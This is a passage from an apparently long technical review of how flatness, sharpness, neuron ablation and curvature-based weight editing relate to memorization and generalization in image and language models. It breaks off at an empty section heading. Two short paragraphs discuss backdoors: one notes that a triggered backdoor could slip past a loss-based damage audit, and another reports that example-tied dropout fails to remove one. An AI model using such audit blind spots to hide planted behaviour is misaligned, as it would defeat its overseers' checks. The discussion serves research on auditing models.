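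In many networks, multiplying the weights of one layer by a number and dividing those of the next layer by the same number changes the sharpness without changing any output. Dinh and colleagues raised this basic objection in 2017, and *Flatness and Generalization* (Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar, 2026) restates it as its starting point.

The smallest example is a network with two weights whose output is w₁ × w₂ × x. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, and both have no error when the input x is 1 and the correct output is 1. Adding 0.1 to w₂ changes the first network's output to 1 × 1.1 = 1.1, for a squared error of 0.01, and the second's to 10 × 0.2 = 2, for a squared error of 1. By this test, the second network is a hundred times more fragile, although before the change the two give identical outputs for every input and so must generalize equally well.

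Making the noise proportional to each weight removes the difference. If w₂ grows by 10%, it becomes 1.1 in the first network and 0.11 in the second, and both output 1.1. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) call the corresponding measure adaptive sharpness, and show in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* that this kind of rescaling cannot change it.

The objection applies to weight-noise tests in general, so a result obtained with the same amount of noise on every weight is hard to interpret. Random pruning avoids the problem because deleting a weight removes its whole contribution, whatever its scale. Deleting w₂, for example, causes an error of 1 in both toy networks. Pruning the smallest weights first avoids the problem only partly. If the experimenter ranks all the weights in the network together, w₂ is removed first in (10, 0.1) but ties with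 w₁ in (1, 1).

### Scale-corrected sharpness in larger networks

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether sharpness predicts generalization well once it is corrected for scale. They mostly studied transformers, because earlier positive results had come from small convolutional networks. A positive τ here means sharper networks made more errors on new data.

They first examined 56 image transformers trained on ImageNet with different settings, whose test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. Sharpness was either unrelated to test error or negatively related to it, so in some comparisons the flattest networks had the highest error. They then examined 72 versions of CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. Other researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) nearly all of these versions on ImageNet. Sharpness did not predict which versions had the lowest ImageNet error. On sketches, artistic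 renderings and deliberately difficult photographs, the sharper versions consistently did better.

A third set contained 50 versions of the language model BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They differed only in their random seed and performed almost equally well on ordinary test sentences, but their error rates ranged from 45% to 95% on one set of sentences designed to expose shortcuts. A measure of brittle learning should distinguish between these models, but the correlation between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04.

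The CLIP result probably has to do with the learning rate. Fine-tuning with a high learning rate led to flatter minima, but it also overwrote more of what CLIP had learned from its much larger original dataset, which hurt performance on unusual images. The sign of the correlation between flatness and generalization therefore depends on whether a high learning rate helps or hurts generalization.

Andriushchenko and colleagues returned to CIFAR-10 to check whether large datasets or incomplete training had caused the failure. They trained 200 convolutional networks and 200 transformers and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among convolutional networks with the same data augmentation, flatter ones did generalize better. Across all the convolutional networks, τ was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether they corrected for the scale of the network's output scores. For transformers without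 that correction, τ was −0.68.

They also used a simple linear model, whose effective weights are products of pairs of trained weights, to explain why no single measure is likely to work everywhere. In this model, a suitably scaled average sharpness equals the sum of the effective weights' absolute values, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest absolute value. A low sum is a good sign when only a few inputs matter, because it favors solutions that ignore the rest, while a low maximum is a good sign when many inputs matter about equally. Choosing between the measures therefore requires knowing something about the data.

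### Sharp networks that generalize and flat ones that don't

More recent experiments include clear cases of sharp networks that generalize. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 from ten pairs of matched starting points. Plain training gave a test accuracy of 72.0%. Adding data augmentation and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which lowers the worst loss close to the current weights, raised it to 90.8%. The more accurate networks were also far sharper, as measured by relative flatness, a scale-corrected measure of curvature in the last layer. Despite the name, higher values mean sharper networks, and the average rose from 35 to 4,971.

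Some of that difference may come from how confident the networks were. The plainly trained networks got virtually every training image right, compared with about 98% for the others. Under the usual loss for classifiers, curvature shrinks toward zero as the probability a network gives the correct answers approaches 1, so a network that fits its training set with near-total confidence looks flat for that reason alone. Andriushchenko and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a linear classifier, where multiplying all the weights by a constant lowered the sharpness. A damage test based on training loss could therefore make an overfitted network look robust.

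Mason-Williams and colleagues also separated sharpness from memorization in a toy problem, classifying points on two concentric rings with a small network. Randomizing some of the labels made the trained networks sharper, as the memorization account predicts. But moving the rings closer together while keeping the labels correct also made them sharper, even though every network then classified all the test points correctly. A sharp minimum may therefore mean only that the network has to draw a fine distinction. Random labels produced values of relative flatness, which is higher for sharper minima, that were orders of magnitude above those for the close rings. Very high sharpness may therefore be more informative than moderate sharpness, at least in a problem this simple.

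Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, varied the amount of training data. They estimated the volume of the region around each minimum where training loss stays below 0.1 by moving the weights in 500 random directions until the loss reached that threshold. A larger volume means a flatter minimum. They trained one group of networks on all 60,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits and another on only 60. When loss was measured on those 60 images, the networks trained only on them had much larger volumes and withstood larger random changes to their weights. However, they classified only about 67% of test digits correctly, compared with about 98% for the networks trained on the full set.

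This result counts against inferring memorization from fragility. A network that has learned 60 images and little else is a natural example of memorization, yet here it was the more robust one, apparently because 60 images constrain the weights much less than 60,000 do. When Fan and colleagues added wrongly labeled images to the training set, the resulting networks had smaller volumes than networks trained without those images. Memorization can therefore occur with flat minima, when the network had too few examples, or with sharp minima, when its examples were contradictory.

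Fan and colleagues found the familiar link between flatness and test accuracy when the data stayed the same. SAM and smaller training batches both led to minima with larger volumes and somewhat better test accuracy. Flatness may therefore help compare training methods on one dataset, even though it is not a reliable comparison across datasets of different sizes.

*Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2026) proves that even perfect flatness does not guarantee good generalization. The paper constructs learning problems with a convex (bowl-shaped) loss in which one solution has zero training loss everywhere within a fixed distance of its weights, but does badly on new data. A sharp solution to the same problem generalizes as well as possible. In another construction, an idealized version of SAM finds a flat solution that generalizes poorly, while ordinary gradient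 descent finds one that generalizes well.

### Attempts to rescue flatness

Vardhan and colleagues point out that those constructions depend on specially designed losses and on inputs of zeros and ones. They studied two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs, where the correct output depends on only a few directions in the data, and asked which solutions are flattest. In the two-weight network above, every setting (a, 1/a) is a perfect solution with curvature 2(a² + 1/a²). Rescaling can raise this without limit but can't bring it below 4, the value at (1, 1). Vardhan and colleagues prove a similar result for the networks they studied. For ReLU units, a large class of poorly generalizing solutions stays at least about √n times as sharp as the flattest solution however one rescales the weights, where n is the number of training examples. If the labels contain little noise and the network can represent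 the true function closely, every solution within a constant factor of the minimum sharpness generalizes.

This link between flatness and generalization is real, but it would be hard to use in an audit because it concerns only the flattest solutions, and an auditor usually doesn't know how flat those would be. Vardhan and colleagues agree that a network with an arbitrary level of flatness may or may not generalize.

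Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, argue that researchers have measured the wrong quantity. They propose the soft rank of the Hessian, which adds up

h / (h + λ)

over all its independent directions, where h is the curvature in a direction and λ is the strength of weight decay. A direction counts as nearly 1 if its curvature is much larger than λ and as nearly 0 if it is much smaller, so the total is roughly the number of directions that the data pin down. Shoham and colleagues prove that the soft rank gives the expected generalization gap for large datasets when the network's stated confidence matches how often it is right and some further statistical conditions hold. For other networks they expect it to be reliable as long as the network isn't too confident when it is wrong.

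They also argue that the rescaling objection fails when training uses weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In the two-weight example, the squared weights add up to 2 for (1, 1) and to 100.01 for (10, 0.1), so training with this penalty would not settle at the second. This answers the objection for networks trained in the ordinary way, but not for networks whose weights someone rescaled afterwards to mislead a test.

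Experimental support for counting curved directions is mixed. Kuhn and colleagues' double-descent experiments included a very similar measure, effective dimensionality divided by the number of weights. Its τ with test loss was −0.02 for one network design and 0.13 for the other. However, Shoham and colleagues' result concerns the gap between training and test loss, not test loss itself.

### Flatness during grokking

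In grokking, a network memorizes its training data first and generalizes later, which should make it easier to tell what generalization depends on. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti, 2026) summarizes an experiment by Han and colleagues (2025) in which relative flatness consistently predicted when generalization began. Networks that the experimenters pushed away from flat solutions generalized much later. Han and colleagues took this as evidence that flatness may be necessary for generalization.

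In September 2026, a critic questioned the way they had pushed. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, notes that the experiment did not use relative flatness itself but a quantity that is easier to compute and never smaller. For one input,

proxy = ‖W‖² × ‖h‖² × (1 − Σp²)

where W holds the last layer's weights, h the signals entering that layer and p the probabilities the network gives to the classes. Those probabilities depend only on differences between the class scores. Take two classes with a single weight each, 2 and 1, and an input signal of 1. The scores are 2 and 1, and the probabilities about 73% and 27%. Adding 10 to both weights makes the scores 12 and 11 and leaves the probabilities alone. Relative flatness doesn't change either. But ‖W‖² goes from 5 to 265, so the proxy becomes 53 times as large for a network that behaves identically.

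Opazo then trained pairs of networks that made the same predictions but whose proxy values differed by a factor of 100. After one training step that included the proxy, the predictions differed within all 45 pairs. In five CIFAR-10 networks, some class probability differed between the two copies by at least 0.99. Subtracting the average weight across classes before computing the proxy kept the predictions within each pair the same.

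The factor of 100 was deliberate, and in ordinary CIFAR-10 networks the uncorrected proxy was only about 10% to 12% larger than the corrected one at the start of the experiment. The defect therefore doesn't show that the original grokking result was an artifact. Opazo's longer training runs don't settle whether true relative flatness is necessary. On CIFAR-10, pushing networks away from flatness lowered accuracy by an average of 10.6 percentage points, and accuracy recovered when the pressure stopped. But this did not consistently produce grokking's characteristic delay between memorization and generalization. The runs on modular addition did not show that delay either, and three of them had not generalized by step 100,000, when observation ended.

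Fan and colleagues' volume measure moved the other way during grokking. They trained a network on about a third of the possible sums modulo 97. Between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, training loss hardly changed and test accuracy rose dramatically, while the volume around the network's minimum shrank steadily. The network became less tolerant of random weight changes as it went from memorizing to generalizing. This doesn't directly contradict Han and colleagues, since relative flatness concerns the last layer and the volume concerns every weight. But whether a network seems to become flatter during grokking could depend on which measure is used.

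### One behavior inside a whole-network average

Even a perfect measure of flatness would describe the network as a whole, and average training loss can hide damage to a few answers just as average accuracy can. Suppose a network has 50,000 training examples and an average loss of 0.01. Prunability allows a 10% rise, to 0.011, which adds up to 50 across all the examples. That total could come from just ten memorized examples whose losses each rise by 5, enough to cut the network's probability for the correct answer from nearly 1 to less than 1%. Pruning would then wipe out all ten memorized answers, but the network would still count as undamaged.

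A backdoor is even easier to miss. An auditor who has only clean data computes the loss without any triggered inputs, so the backdoor could survive the damage or disappear without affecting that loss. It would affect the measured flatness only if planting it had also changed the curvature of the loss on clean inputs.

High sharpness isn't specific to memorization either. Worst-case sharpness can come from a single direction in the weights that many behaviors share, and moving the weights in that direction would damage both general and memorized answers. Average sharpness can be high because the network makes many fine but legitimate distinctions, as in the example of the two rings.

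Measuring the loss on a single example, or the curvature of that loss, avoids averaging over examples. The investigator still needs a comparison, such as an equally difficult example that the network never saw in training, because a hard example can be fragile whether or not the network memorized it.

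## Counting the neurons behind a single answer

To find out which answers a network has memorized, an investigator can count how many units must be removed to change its answer to each example. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) found that answers for mislabeled images changed after about a third as many removals as answers for correctly labeled ones. A low count might indicate memorization, or it might only show that the answer is easy to disturb for any reason.

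### Searching for the units that matter to one image

Maini and colleagues trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10 after changing 10% of the training labels to a random wrong class. By the end of training, the networks gave almost every mislabeled image its wrong label. For a single training image, the researchers then found the unit whose removal would most raise the loss on that image while having little effect on the loss for a random batch of other training images. They set that unit to zero and repeated the calculation on the damaged network until its answer for the image changed.

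Each step picks the unit j in layer l with the largest value of

[ ∇_l ( ℓ(F(x_i), y_i) − (1/n) Σ ℓ(F(x), y) ) ]_j

where ℓ(F(x_i), y_i) is the loss on the chosen image x_i with its training label y_i, and the sum runs over the n images in the reference batch. The gradient ∇_l gives the rate at which the difference between the two losses changes as layer l changes. Without the second term, the search might pick units that the whole network relies on, like the three critical neurons in the 72-billion-parameter language model, and almost any answer would change after a few removals.

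F is the network's average output over five copies of the image, each with different random noise added. Image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to change the network's answer. A gradient search could exploit the same weakness by finding a unit whose removal happens to push this exact image over a decision boundary. Averaging over noisy copies makes the search less likely to pick such a unit.

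The search is greedy. It takes the step that looks best each time and never goes back, so it can miss a smaller set of units whose removal would also change the answer. Gradients also describe the effects of small changes, and setting a unit to zero can be a large change. The count is therefore an upper limit on the smallest number of removals that would change the answer.

### Five units against sixteen

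Changing the network's answer took an average of 5.1 removals for 1,000 mislabeled images and 15.7 for 1,000 clean ones. More than 90% of the mislabeled images needed fewer than 10. Accuracy on the rest of the training set was about 10% higher after the removals for a mislabeled image than after those for a clean one. The critical units for both kinds of image were spread over much the same layers.

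Maini and colleagues then used the count to find mislabeled images. They measured its success by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen mislabeled image gets a lower count than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The count's AUC was 0.89, compared with 0.87 for a method based on how long the network takes to learn each example and 0.93 for one based on how quickly it forgets an example left out of further training.

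Unlike those methods, the count needs no record of training, which would suit an auditor who has only the finished network. However, the experimenters averaged each image's count over about 30 training runs, which an auditor with one network could not do. False alarms are also a problem when most labels are correct. Suppose a threshold flags 80% of the mislabeled images and 20% of the clean ones, which is compatible with an AUC of 0.89. Among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, it would flag 4,000 of the 5,000 mislabeled ones and 9,000 of the 45,000 clean ones, so about 69% of the flags would be wrong.

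A count of five means that deleting five well-chosen units is enough to change the answer, not that the answer is stored in only five units. In the invented example of footprint and redundancy, a single route through 50 units has a count of one, because losing any of the 50 breaks it. Mislabeled answers could have low counts because they use few units, or because they use many units and have no backup. Only the second explanation fits easily with the finding that networks trained on shuffled labels are fragile under random ablation, since random damage would seldom hit an answer's units if it used very few.

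Experiments on whole layers show that memorized answers are somewhat redundant. Maini and colleagues reset one layer to its untrained state, froze the others, and retrained the reset layer on clean images only. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the mislabeled images their wrong labels, so the other layers must have held enough information to reproduce them. A memorized answer can therefore survive the replacement of an entire layer and still change when the search removes a handful of channels.

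### Example-tied dropout

The low counts suggested that training might be able to confine memorized answers to units chosen in advance. Maini and colleagues tried this with example-tied dropout. In each layer, a fixed share of the units stays on for every example. Each training example also turns on its own random selection of the remaining units, which stays the same throughout training. After training, the experimenters switch off all the remaining units.

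*Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) gives an explanation of why this works. Training on other examples tends to weaken what the shared units store about one example's peculiarities, but the example's own units are protected. The peculiarities therefore build up in those units, while patterns common to many examples build up in the shared ones.

The table gives accuracy before and after the experimenters switched off the memorization units. For mislabeled images, accuracy means agreement with the wrong label. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

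| Dataset | Mislabeled training images | Clean training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

On CIFAR-10, networks with ordinary dropout or with a comparable share of their weights missing still learned at least 99.5% of the wrong labels, so having fewer active units does not alone explain the effect. But example-tied dropout changes how a network learns, so its success does not show that ordinary training puts memorized answers in separate units. Ghosal and colleagues, who adapted the method to language models, found that ordinary training tends to entangle memorized natural text with general language ability.

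The method also misses a backdoor. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, tested it on image classifiers with 1,000 corrupted training examples. It worked well when the labels were wrong at random but failed when the corrupted images shared a trigger and a target label. Because many examples shared this regular pattern, the network learned it in the shared units, which stay on.

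### Rare examples and shortcuts

On CIFAR-10, switching off the memorization units lowered the network's accuracy on clean training images by 9.1 percentage points. Because there are nine times as many clean images as mislabeled ones, the network lost about 4,100 correct answers, compared with about 4,800 wrong labels removed. Nearly half of the answers that depended on these units were therefore for images whose labels the experimenters had not changed. Maini and colleagues found that most of the clean images the network now got wrong were ambiguous, unusual or mislabeled in the original dataset.

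Losing the unusual examples isn't necessarily an improvement, because Feldman and Zhang found that rare but genuine examples can be useful. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose here, but this network had also learned thousands of deliberately wrong labels. Removing those could have helped accuracy more than losing useful rare examples hurt it.

In *FairDropout*, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025) applied the greedy search to a dataset without added label noise. They trained a larger network to tell whether people in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, have blond hair. Blond men make up only about 1% of the training images, so the network can do well by treating gender as a clue to hair color. They ran the search on 100 images of blond men and 100 images from other groups. The network's answers for blond men changed after considerably fewer removals than its answers for the other images, and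 those removals reduced training accuracy less in the network's worst group.

Nanfack and Belilovsky interpret this as memorization, because the network also did much better on blond men in the training set than on new ones. They then removed the critical units for one training image of a blond man at a time and measured test accuracy for the worst group. That accuracy improved in about 75% of cases, so most of these units seem to have hurt accuracy on new images from that group.

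Training with example-tied dropout helped too. In one CelebA experiment, worst-group test accuracy leveled off at around 45% with the memorization units on and around 80% with them off. The gains were usually smaller in a comparison across five datasets with each method's settings tuned. Worst-group accuracy rose from 69.1% to 75.6% on CelebA and from 68.6% to 70.6% on chest X-rays. The gain was larger on Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, where accuracy rose from 57.6% to 77.8%.

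The labels for blond men were not deliberately wrong, so a low count does not show that a label is bad. It may not show memorization either. If the network treats being male as evidence against blond hair, it may score "blond" only slightly above "not blond" for a blond man, and removing a few units could change the answer. The same could happen with a blond man the network had never seen. A comparison with equally difficult unseen images would help settle this, but neither the CIFAR-10 study nor the CelebA study reports one.

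The same doubt applies to the results of You, Dai and colleagues (2025) in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. They ranked the channels of a Waterbirds classifier by the size of the loss gradient for each group of images, then zeroed the top one, two or three. Training accuracy shifted by up to 11.96 percentage points for birds on the unusual background (the minority groups) and by at most 2.15 points for birds on the usual one. Changing critical channels lowered minority-group accuracy on training images but left it relatively stable on test images, which supports their view that these channels hold memorized answers. However, the undamaged network correctly classified only 48% of the training images of landbirds on water. Many of those images may have been close to the boundary between the two answers, where slight damage can change the result.

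Memorized answers can also have high counts. Maini and colleagues repeated their layer experiments on CIFAR-10 and MNIST without added label noise, treating an image as memorized if networks trained without it would usually get it wrong. No single layer mattered for these atypical images, although two layers had seemed to matter for mislabeled images. They concluded that memorization of atypical examples is more dispersed. If so, the search is more sensitive to random wrong labels than to the rare, valid examples that make up much of the memorization in ordinary networks.

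Image generators are a clearer exception. *Finding NeMo* (2024) reports that switching off one or two neurons stopped a generator from reproducing some of its training images, and that the same neuron could have this role for several prompts. But the most strongly memorized images depended on many neurons in several layers, so an investigator who treated a low neuron count as the sign of memorization would miss them.

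Even when removing a few neurons changes an answer, the network may still be able to produce the original answer in another way. In *Finding DoRI*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) pruned the supposed memorization neurons from an image generator. With the original prompts, the share of memorized images it could reproduce fell from 98% to 20%. Replacing the prompts with numerical inputs found by search raised that share to 99%, although the same search did not make the generator reproduce images it had not memorized. The pruning methods also selected different weights for different inputs that produced the same image. The neuron count therefore describes how one input leads to the answer, and may be a poor measure of how much memorized content remains.

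### Separating a rule from its exceptions

Memorization is easier to distinguish from general knowledge in arithmetic than in photographs, because the correct rule is known. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained a network with 500 hidden neurons on addition modulo 97. They used half the possible number pairs for training and gave 35% of those pairs random labels. The network learned almost all the random labels and still got nearly every withheld pair right.

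Neurons that contribute to the general rule have periodic weights, which rise and fall like a wave as the input number increases. To measure this, Doshi and colleagues split each neuron's weights into waves of different frequencies and calculated the inverse participation ratio:

IPR = Σ|c_k|⁴ / (Σ|c_k|²)²

where c_k is the strength of frequency component k. The ratio is 1 if all the strength is in one component and 1/n if it is spread equally over n of them. Each neuron's score is the average for its three sets of weights. The scores formed two distinct groups, one strongly periodic and one not.

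Doshi and colleagues then removed neurons one at a time. When they removed the least periodic neurons first, the network steadily lost its corrupted answers but kept high accuracy on clean training pairs and withheld pairs. When they removed the most periodic neurons first, the network kept the corrupted answers but lost accuracy on clean and withheld pairs. This is stronger evidence than a difference in counts, because each kind of damage impaired one ability and spared the other. It also rules out the possibility that the corrupted answers were just easier to disturb.

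Many neurons must have contributed to several wrong answers, because there were about 1,650 corrupted sums (35% of half the 97² = 9,409 pairs) and only 500 neurons. The general rule also depends on many neurons, and Doshi and colleagues emphasize that all the periodic neurons carry out the addition together. But the rule needs only 49 frequencies, so the network has room for several neurons at each one. Doshi and colleagues suggest that this redundancy is why dropout favors the general rule over memorization.

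In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained networks with up to 4,097 hidden neurons on addition modulo 113, with as many as 80% of the training labels wrong. They ranked neurons by strength, an estimate of each neuron's maximum contribution to the output. They selected one set by counting down from the strongest neuron, stopping at the number that gave the best accuracy on held-out pairs. They then counted up from the weakest neuron to find the smallest set that could reproduce the wrong labels to a chosen accuracy. The two sets did not overlap in sufficiently wide networks.

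This lack of overlap is limited evidence of separation, because the two sets come from opposite ends of one ranking and can't overlap if the network has enough neurons for both. Keeping only the top set did improve accuracy on new pairs, especially when few labels were wrong. But Liu and Lu got much better results by keeping every neuron and filtering its weights so that only the strongest frequency remained, which recovered near-perfect test accuracy even with 80% wrong labels. Filtering only the top neurons gave lower accuracy than filtering the whole network, so the discarded neurons must have held part of the rule.

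The two studies used different activation functions and levels of label noise, which may explain why pruning separated the rule from its exceptions more cleanly in the first. In both studies, the cleanest separation required knowing that the rule for addition is periodic. Liu and Lu's strength score doesn't require that knowledge, and it also improved accuracy on modular multiplication, where ranking neurons by periodicity didn't noticeably help. An auditor who doesn't know the form of the general rule would have to rely on such a score, and would probably remove some of the rule along with the memorized answers.

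## Removing memorized text from language models, and what else breaks

A language model has memorized a passage verbatim if, given the opening words, it can reproduce the rest exactly as it appeared in its training data. Several research groups have tried to stop this recitation by deleting parts of a model. Most of their methods need a list of the passages to remove, but one works without a list by deleting the parts of the weights that have the least effect on the average loss. This reduces recitation the most, but it also impairs arithmetic and recall of rare facts, while logical reasoning hardly changes.

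### Ranking parts of the weights by curvature

Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, published the method in 2025 in *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*. They applied it to the feed-forward blocks of transformers, which process each token's signals separately after the attention heads have brought in information from earlier tokens. Each block contains large weight matrices, which are tables of weights that turn one list of signals into another.

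The researchers first run a random sample of training text through the model. For each token they record a, the list of signals entering a weight matrix, and g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the signals leaving it. They calculate the loss against tokens drawn from the model's own predictions, so the text needs no labels.

They then use these records to estimate the curvature of the average loss. An exact calculation is out of reach. A matrix with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so the full Hessian table has a trillion entries. Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature (K-FAC) replaces the Hessian with two much smaller tables:

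curvature ≈ G ⊗ A, where A = average of aaᵀ and G = average of ggᵀ

A describes which input signals tend to be active together, and G describes which output signals tend to affect the loss together. In this example, each has only a million entries. The symbol ⊗ means that every entry of A is multiplied by every entry of G. The approximation treats the inputs and gradients as unrelated.

Next, the researchers split the weight matrix W into components. A has a set of independent input directions v_j, each with a strength α_j, and G has a set of output directions u_i with strengths γ_i. Every pairing of an output direction with an input direction gives one component:

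W = Σ c_ij u_i v_jᵀ, where component ij has curvature γ_i × α_j

Finally, they rank the components by curvature, keep the highest-ranked ones until they account for a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero. For example, a tiny matrix with strengths 9 and 1 for its inputs and 4 and 1 for its outputs has four components, with curvatures 36, 9, 4 and 1. The first accounts for 72% of the total, so a threshold of 60% would delete the other three.

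### Sharp for one example, flat on average

Deleting flat directions to remove memorized text seems backwards, because the loss usually curves sharply around memorized examples. In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy proposed measuring how far a network has memorized a training image by the curvature of the loss around that image, and checked this measure against Feldman and Zhang's memorization scores. They measured curvature with respect to changes in the image, but the same intuition applies to changes in the weights. If a model has stored one exact passage, a small change to the relevant weights can ruin its recall of that passage.

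The difference comes from averaging curvature over many texts. Suppose a sample contains 1,000 texts. One direction in the weights has a curvature of 100 for a single memorized text and 0 for the other 999, so its average curvature is 0.1. Another direction has a curvature of 1 for every text, so its average is 1. The first direction is a hundred times sharper than the second for the memorized text, but ten times flatter on average. A second memorized text would probably depend on a different direction, so its curvature would not add to that of the first.

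Low average curvature therefore means that few texts depend on a component. Those texts may be memorized passages or ordinary texts that require an unusual skill.

### Recitation before and after the edit

Goodfire's researchers tested the method on OLMo-2 7B, an openly released language model. They collected passages from its training corpus that the model could continue exactly, and 512 historical quotations whose last eight tokens it could supply. They edited the feed-forward blocks in layers 23 to 25, keeping 60% of the curvature in two matrices per block.

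For comparison, they used BalancedSubnet, a supervised method from *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024). It trains a mask that selects weights for deletion. The training favors deletions that raise the loss on a list of memorized passages and penalizes those that harm the model's performance on other text. They also tried singular value decomposition (SVD), which ranks the parts of a weight matrix by size, without using the loss.

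| OLMo-2 7B | Corpus passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

BalancedSubnet had trained on half of the collected corpus passages, and the table shows results for the other half. Neither method had used the quotations. The curvature edit therefore affected memorized text in general, while BalancedSubnet worked much better on passages like those it had trained on. Exact matching can exaggerate such a result. When the researchers also accepted continuations that were at least 75% similar, the model with the curvature edit still produced only 23.8% of the quotations, compared with 79.0% after BalancedSubnet.

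The method needs no labels to rank the components, but its developers used known memorized passages to decide which layers to edit and how much to delete. They tried combinations of up to three layers and thresholds from 60% to 90%. An auditor without any memorized passages would not know which layers to damage.

SVD did almost as well as the curvature edit on this model, so the recitation figures alone are weak evidence that curvature is the right thing to measure. The difference was larger in the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, where the curvature edit left 27.7% of quotations intact and SVD left 39.6%, with similar perplexity.

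The edit also failed to remove some famous text. The edited 7-billion-parameter model still continued the US Constitution correctly when given its opening words, and it continued the first sentence of *Harry Potter* almost word for word, although it added "London" after "Privet Drive". Goodfire acknowledges that the method can be heavy-handed and that some memorized examples may remain.

### Wrong labels in image models

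Goodfire's researchers also trained a vision transformer to classify images, after giving 10% of the training images random labels. Before the edit, the model gave 81.6% of those images their wrong training labels and 10.5% their true labels. After the edit, the figures were 3.5% and 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. SVD removed as many wrong labels but recovered fewer true ones (58.9%), and it barely changed accuracy on new images.

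The recovery of correct labels is stronger evidence than the loss of recited text. A damaged model can fail to recite a passage for many reasons, but it is unlikely to name the right object in two-thirds of mislabeled images unless it had also learned what such objects look like. The result depends on weight decay during training, however. Memorized and ordinary images separated more clearly when the researchers used higher weight decay, with a jump at around the standard value.

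In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test with networks small enough to calculate each layer's curvature exactly. They added 500 images of random noise with arbitrary labels to CIFAR-10 and trained a convolutional network until it classified everything correctly. In the first layer, keeping only the 45 directions with the highest curvature preserved nearly all of the accuracy on real images but less than 30% of the accuracy on the noise images. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as they kept more directions, so no threshold could separate them.

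The data used to measure curvature also mattered. When Bernstein and colleagues gave 10% of the real images wrong labels, they could separate wrong answers from general ability fairly well in one of the later layers, provided they calculated the curvature from correctly labeled images only. The separation became weaker when they included the mislabeled images, and it broke down when they edited all the layers together. An investigator may therefore need clean data to find the memorized answers, which is hard to get if nobody knows which answers are memorized.

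Their last experiment removed memorized rules instead of memorized examples. They trained small transformers to work out a linear rule from pairs of numbers in the input and apply it to a new number. The models first learned to do this for any rule, then memorized the limited set of rules in their training data and became worse at new ones. Deleting low-curvature directions from one feed-forward layer made the models worse at the memorized rules but recovered about half the performance they had lost on new ones. The same edit to the attention layer in that block only made the models worse.

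### Skills that break along with recitation

Goodfire's researchers ran the edited OLMo-2 7B on a range of tests and compared its scores with those of the original.

| Kind of task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied (open-book) | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory (closed-book) | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
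| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

This ranking is the most important result for damage tests. Mathematics survived less well than logical reasoning, which suggests that memorized behaviors are not the only fragile ones.

Part of the ranking could come from how the tests are scored. Suppose a model gets 76% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would get 50%. If damage destroys half of its advantage over guessing, it will score 63%, which is 83% of the original score. Guessing rarely gets a sum right, so the same loss of ability would roughly halve an arithmetic score. Two comparisons avoid most of this problem. On the trivia test TriviaQA, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 64.8% when the model had to answer from memory, but only from 76.0% to 72.0% when it could read a relevant text. On a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while the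 computer science score stayed at about 26%.

The errors in mathematics were mostly mistakes in calculation. In one problem from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model produced the same reasoning as the original, correctly found 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, and wrote out the sum 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Its accuracy on the whole test fell from 67.5% to 44.7%.

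Higher scores on reasoning tests don't necessarily mean better reasoning. On a test of Boolean expressions, which combine "true" and "false" with "and", "or" and "not", the score rose from 76.4% to 81.2%. In one example that the researchers present as an improvement, both models wrongly concluded that "False or not (True)" is true. The edited model got the right final answer only because it then replaced an "or" with an "and".

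The edited model lost only 2.4 percentage points on average across 27 tasks from a benchmark of difficult problems, but this average hides much larger losses on some tasks. Scores fell from 29.2% to 11.6% on multistep arithmetic and from 62.4% to 39.6% on counting objects.

### Whether arithmetic is memorized

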